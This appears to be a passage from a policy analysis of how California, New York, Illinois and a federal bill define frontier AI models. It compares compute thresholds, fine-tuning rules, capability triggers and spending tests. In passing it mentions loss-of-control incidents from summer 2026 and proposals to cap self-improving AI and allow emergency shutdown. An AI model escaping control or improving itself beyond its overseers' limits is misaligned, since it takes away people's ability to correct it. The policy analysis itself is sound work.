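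The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. On that reasoning, it is worth covering systems that become dangerous through scaffolding while their models stay below 10^26 operations, because officials have little evidence about them. The same reasoning favours asking the companies for information before imposing stricter rules on them.

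John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 study for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same argument could also apply to the definitions, since a fixed number of operations can become outdated as the technology changes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited reach but concedes that its definition of a frontier model "still leaves room for improvement".

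### The governor's recommendations

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 announcement from the Governor of California, lists recommendations that a state agency drew up after consulting four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

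The definition of a frontier model would matter less if the Legislature adopted the listed recommendations, though none of them changes it. Taken literally, "all AI companies" includes a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model without training one itself. Testing throughout deployment could also cover memory and tools that a developer adds after release. The recommendations would answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models may be as dangerous as large ones. Legislators would still have to define an AI company, and a loose definition could include any business with a chatbot.

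Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

### The December bills

On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with Attorney General Rob Bonta's support. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the compute used to build more capable systems, or delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes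 the bill's limits as "speed limits". Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

None of these accounts mentions a change to the 10^26 test. The bill would add a second measure, based on how much compute a company uses each month and for what purpose. That measure could include work that SB 53 doesn't count, such as using thousands of chips to run models that search for better scaffolds, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on a small scale. This work is research and development, but it doesn't add to any model's training total.

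Another bill introduced that day, Assembly Bill 1, would change the definition of a large frontier developer. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the term would cover developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 currently uses a revenue threshold. A start-up with a frontier model, no sales and a $2 billion research budget would therefore move into this more strictly regulated tier. A retailer with $10 billion in sales that fine-tunes a frontier model for $8,000 would stay out of it, even if it had to count the original developer's compute.

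At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so a company that completed one within a year would nearly always count as large, and few companies would be left in the lighter tier. At $1 an hour, more companies would again fall into the lighter tier.

Bauer-Kahan's bill would also require every frontier developer to assess its frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. It would extend incident reporting to the kinds of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large frontier developers, where they could notice a major new tool or memory system even if the company had not released a new version.

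KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports another package of bills, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes the moratorium bill to State Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill's scope would depend on how it defines self-improvement. An agent that rewrites its own tools improves itself without any training. A ban on AI that designs its successor might not cover that agent, while a ban on AI that improves its own performance might cover systems with ordinary persistent memory.

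### Illinois and Congress

Illinois seems to have chosen much the same definition as California and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats Illinois's SB 315 as part of a single framework emerging from the three states. It reports that an early federal draft "largely aligns" with their definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. If the states' definitions do match, Illinois's also depends on the compute used to train a foundation model, so adding tools to a model below the threshold would not bring it under the law.

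A later federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to define changes to a model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but counts compute for "other substantial modification", where the state laws have "other material modifications". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and "adding a new feature". Persistent memory is a new feature in any ordinary sense, so a developer that added it could have to produce a new transparency report under this bill.

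The same definition works less well for counting compute. It defines a substantial modification as a change to a frontier model, but the count also needs to include changes to models still below the threshold. A regulator could also argue that "computing for" a new feature includes all the compute used to run it, because the definition refers to deployment rather than training. In the state laws, the neighbouring words "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning" help defeat that argument, but an express definition would give those words less weight.

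The bill would also make it easier to argue that a fine-tuner must count the original developer's compute. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using enough compute, and omits the states' requirement that "the person has used" that compute. A fine-tuner could still reply that it did not train the model with all of that compute.

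The federal bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency but could only raise the compute threshold, never lower it. Such advances are normally a reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

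The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office explains that states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress passed the bill, California's Legislature might have little power to follow the advice in the state's review.

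### Five ways to redraw the definitions

The table starts with a model trained using 9 × 10^25 operations. Someone then either trains it with another 2 × 10^25 operations or leaves the weights unchanged and adds memory and tools. The cells show whether the resulting model or system would be covered and have a responsible developer. The last row assumes that company spending replaces the compute threshold.

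| Rule | Original developer trains it further | Another company trains it further | Original developer adds memory and tools | Another company adds memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current state laws** | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| **With SB 1047's derivatives clause** | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| **With the EU's one-third rule** | Yes | Not unless it adds more than 3 × 10^25 | No | No |
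| **With inference compute counted** | Yes | After enough use | After enough use | After enough use |
| **With a capability trigger** | Yes | If it passes the mark | If it passes the mark | If it passes the mark |
| **With coverage by company spending** | If the developer spends enough | If that company spends enough | If the developer spends enough | If that company spends enough |

A revived derivatives clause would make no difference here, because SB 1047's clause applied only to copies of models that were already covered. If the original model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, all four changes would produce derivatives. The clause would be easy to apply, since the original developer knows whether its model is covered before anyone modifies it. But it would make that developer responsible for other people's changes. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that under the 2024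 rule the original developer would be "still responsible" after smaller amounts of fine-tuning.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill that contained that clause. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to its effect on open-weight models, and in 2025 three trade groups asked California not to hold original developers responsible for models that others had substantially modified. A new clause would also add less now, because large frontier developers should already consider foreseeable combinations with other software when they assess catastrophic risk.

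Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model takes on a provider's responsibilities if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. A Californian version of that fallback would set the cutoff at 3.3 × 10^25 operations, close to SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, and would largely solve the problem Curl raises of base models whose training compute is secret.

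This rule would close part of the gap left by successive training. Suppose three companies in turn train the same model, each using 4 × 10^25 operations. The last adds half as much compute as the first two combined, so it would become responsible for the finished model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. A hospital that adds 6 × 10^21 operations to a frontier model would remain exempt. If the original model used more than 3 × 10^26 operations, a company that added a third as much would itself use more than 10^26, so it would already be a frontier developer under the current laws.

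The one-third rule is simple, allows early determination and aligns with international rules, but it doesn't address memory or tools. The trade groups complained in 2025 that downstream fine-tuning could increase risk, and the rule would address that complaint without burdening the original developer. Companies such as Cursor would have the most reason to oppose it, because they could take on duties once their models passed 10^26 operations in total.

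Counting inference compute would cover systems with memory and tools only if people used them heavily. A dangerous agent with few users might never cross the threshold, though a popular chatbot could within weeks. The law would also have to specify which company's compute total increases when one company's agent calls another's model over the internet.

A limit on compute per task would address Ansari's complaint that the definitions neglect inference better than a running total would. Either rule would require someone to collect compute figures. Becker's monthly reports would supply some of them, but only for large frontier developers, whose models are mostly covered already.

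Of these rules, only a capability trigger could cover all four changes based on what the resulting system can do. In 2024 trade groups and a Senate committee found SB 1047's early benchmark test unclear. In his veto message, Newsom nevertheless favoured looking at systems' actual risks, and Bommasani and colleagues also saw merit in that approach.

The best version would keep 10^26 as the default and let the state add particular systems after independent testing, with notice before any duties began. The licensed verification organisations that California is setting up under a recent law, SB 813, could run the tests. The state should not rely only on a company's own results, since a company that wanted to stay outside the law could avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If another company had added the memory and tools, the duties should fall mainly on that company because it controls them,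 though this could be a heavy burden for a small start-up.

A narrower trigger would be much less burdensome. The state could use new capabilities only to decide when an existing frontier developer must update its report, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Arnold and Bernardo argued in 2025 that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion, and a reporting duty need not use the same test as the definition of a frontier model. The narrower trigger would address memory added to a covered model without affecting models below the threshold, and would require an extra assessment and some paperwork.

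Coverage by company has the most support among the recent proposals, though usually as a second test. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to have had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the previous 36 months. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised on *Trust but Verify* and now works at OpenAI, drafted a statute that defines research spending by standard accounting rules and excludes some general overhead. Auditors can check these figures more easily than they can count operations. But under both the federal bill and Bauer-Kahan's, spending matters only if the company trains a frontier model, so neither would add any of the four changes to the current laws.

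A spending test would cover those changes only if it replaced the compute threshold. A covered company would then have duties for its distilled models and agents as well as its largest models, as under the July 2025 draft of SB 53. It would also have to document many harmless ones. The trade groups warned in 2025 that small companies could build dangerous models. A spending test would not cover a five-person company that gives a capable open-weight model the tools and memory to break into networks.
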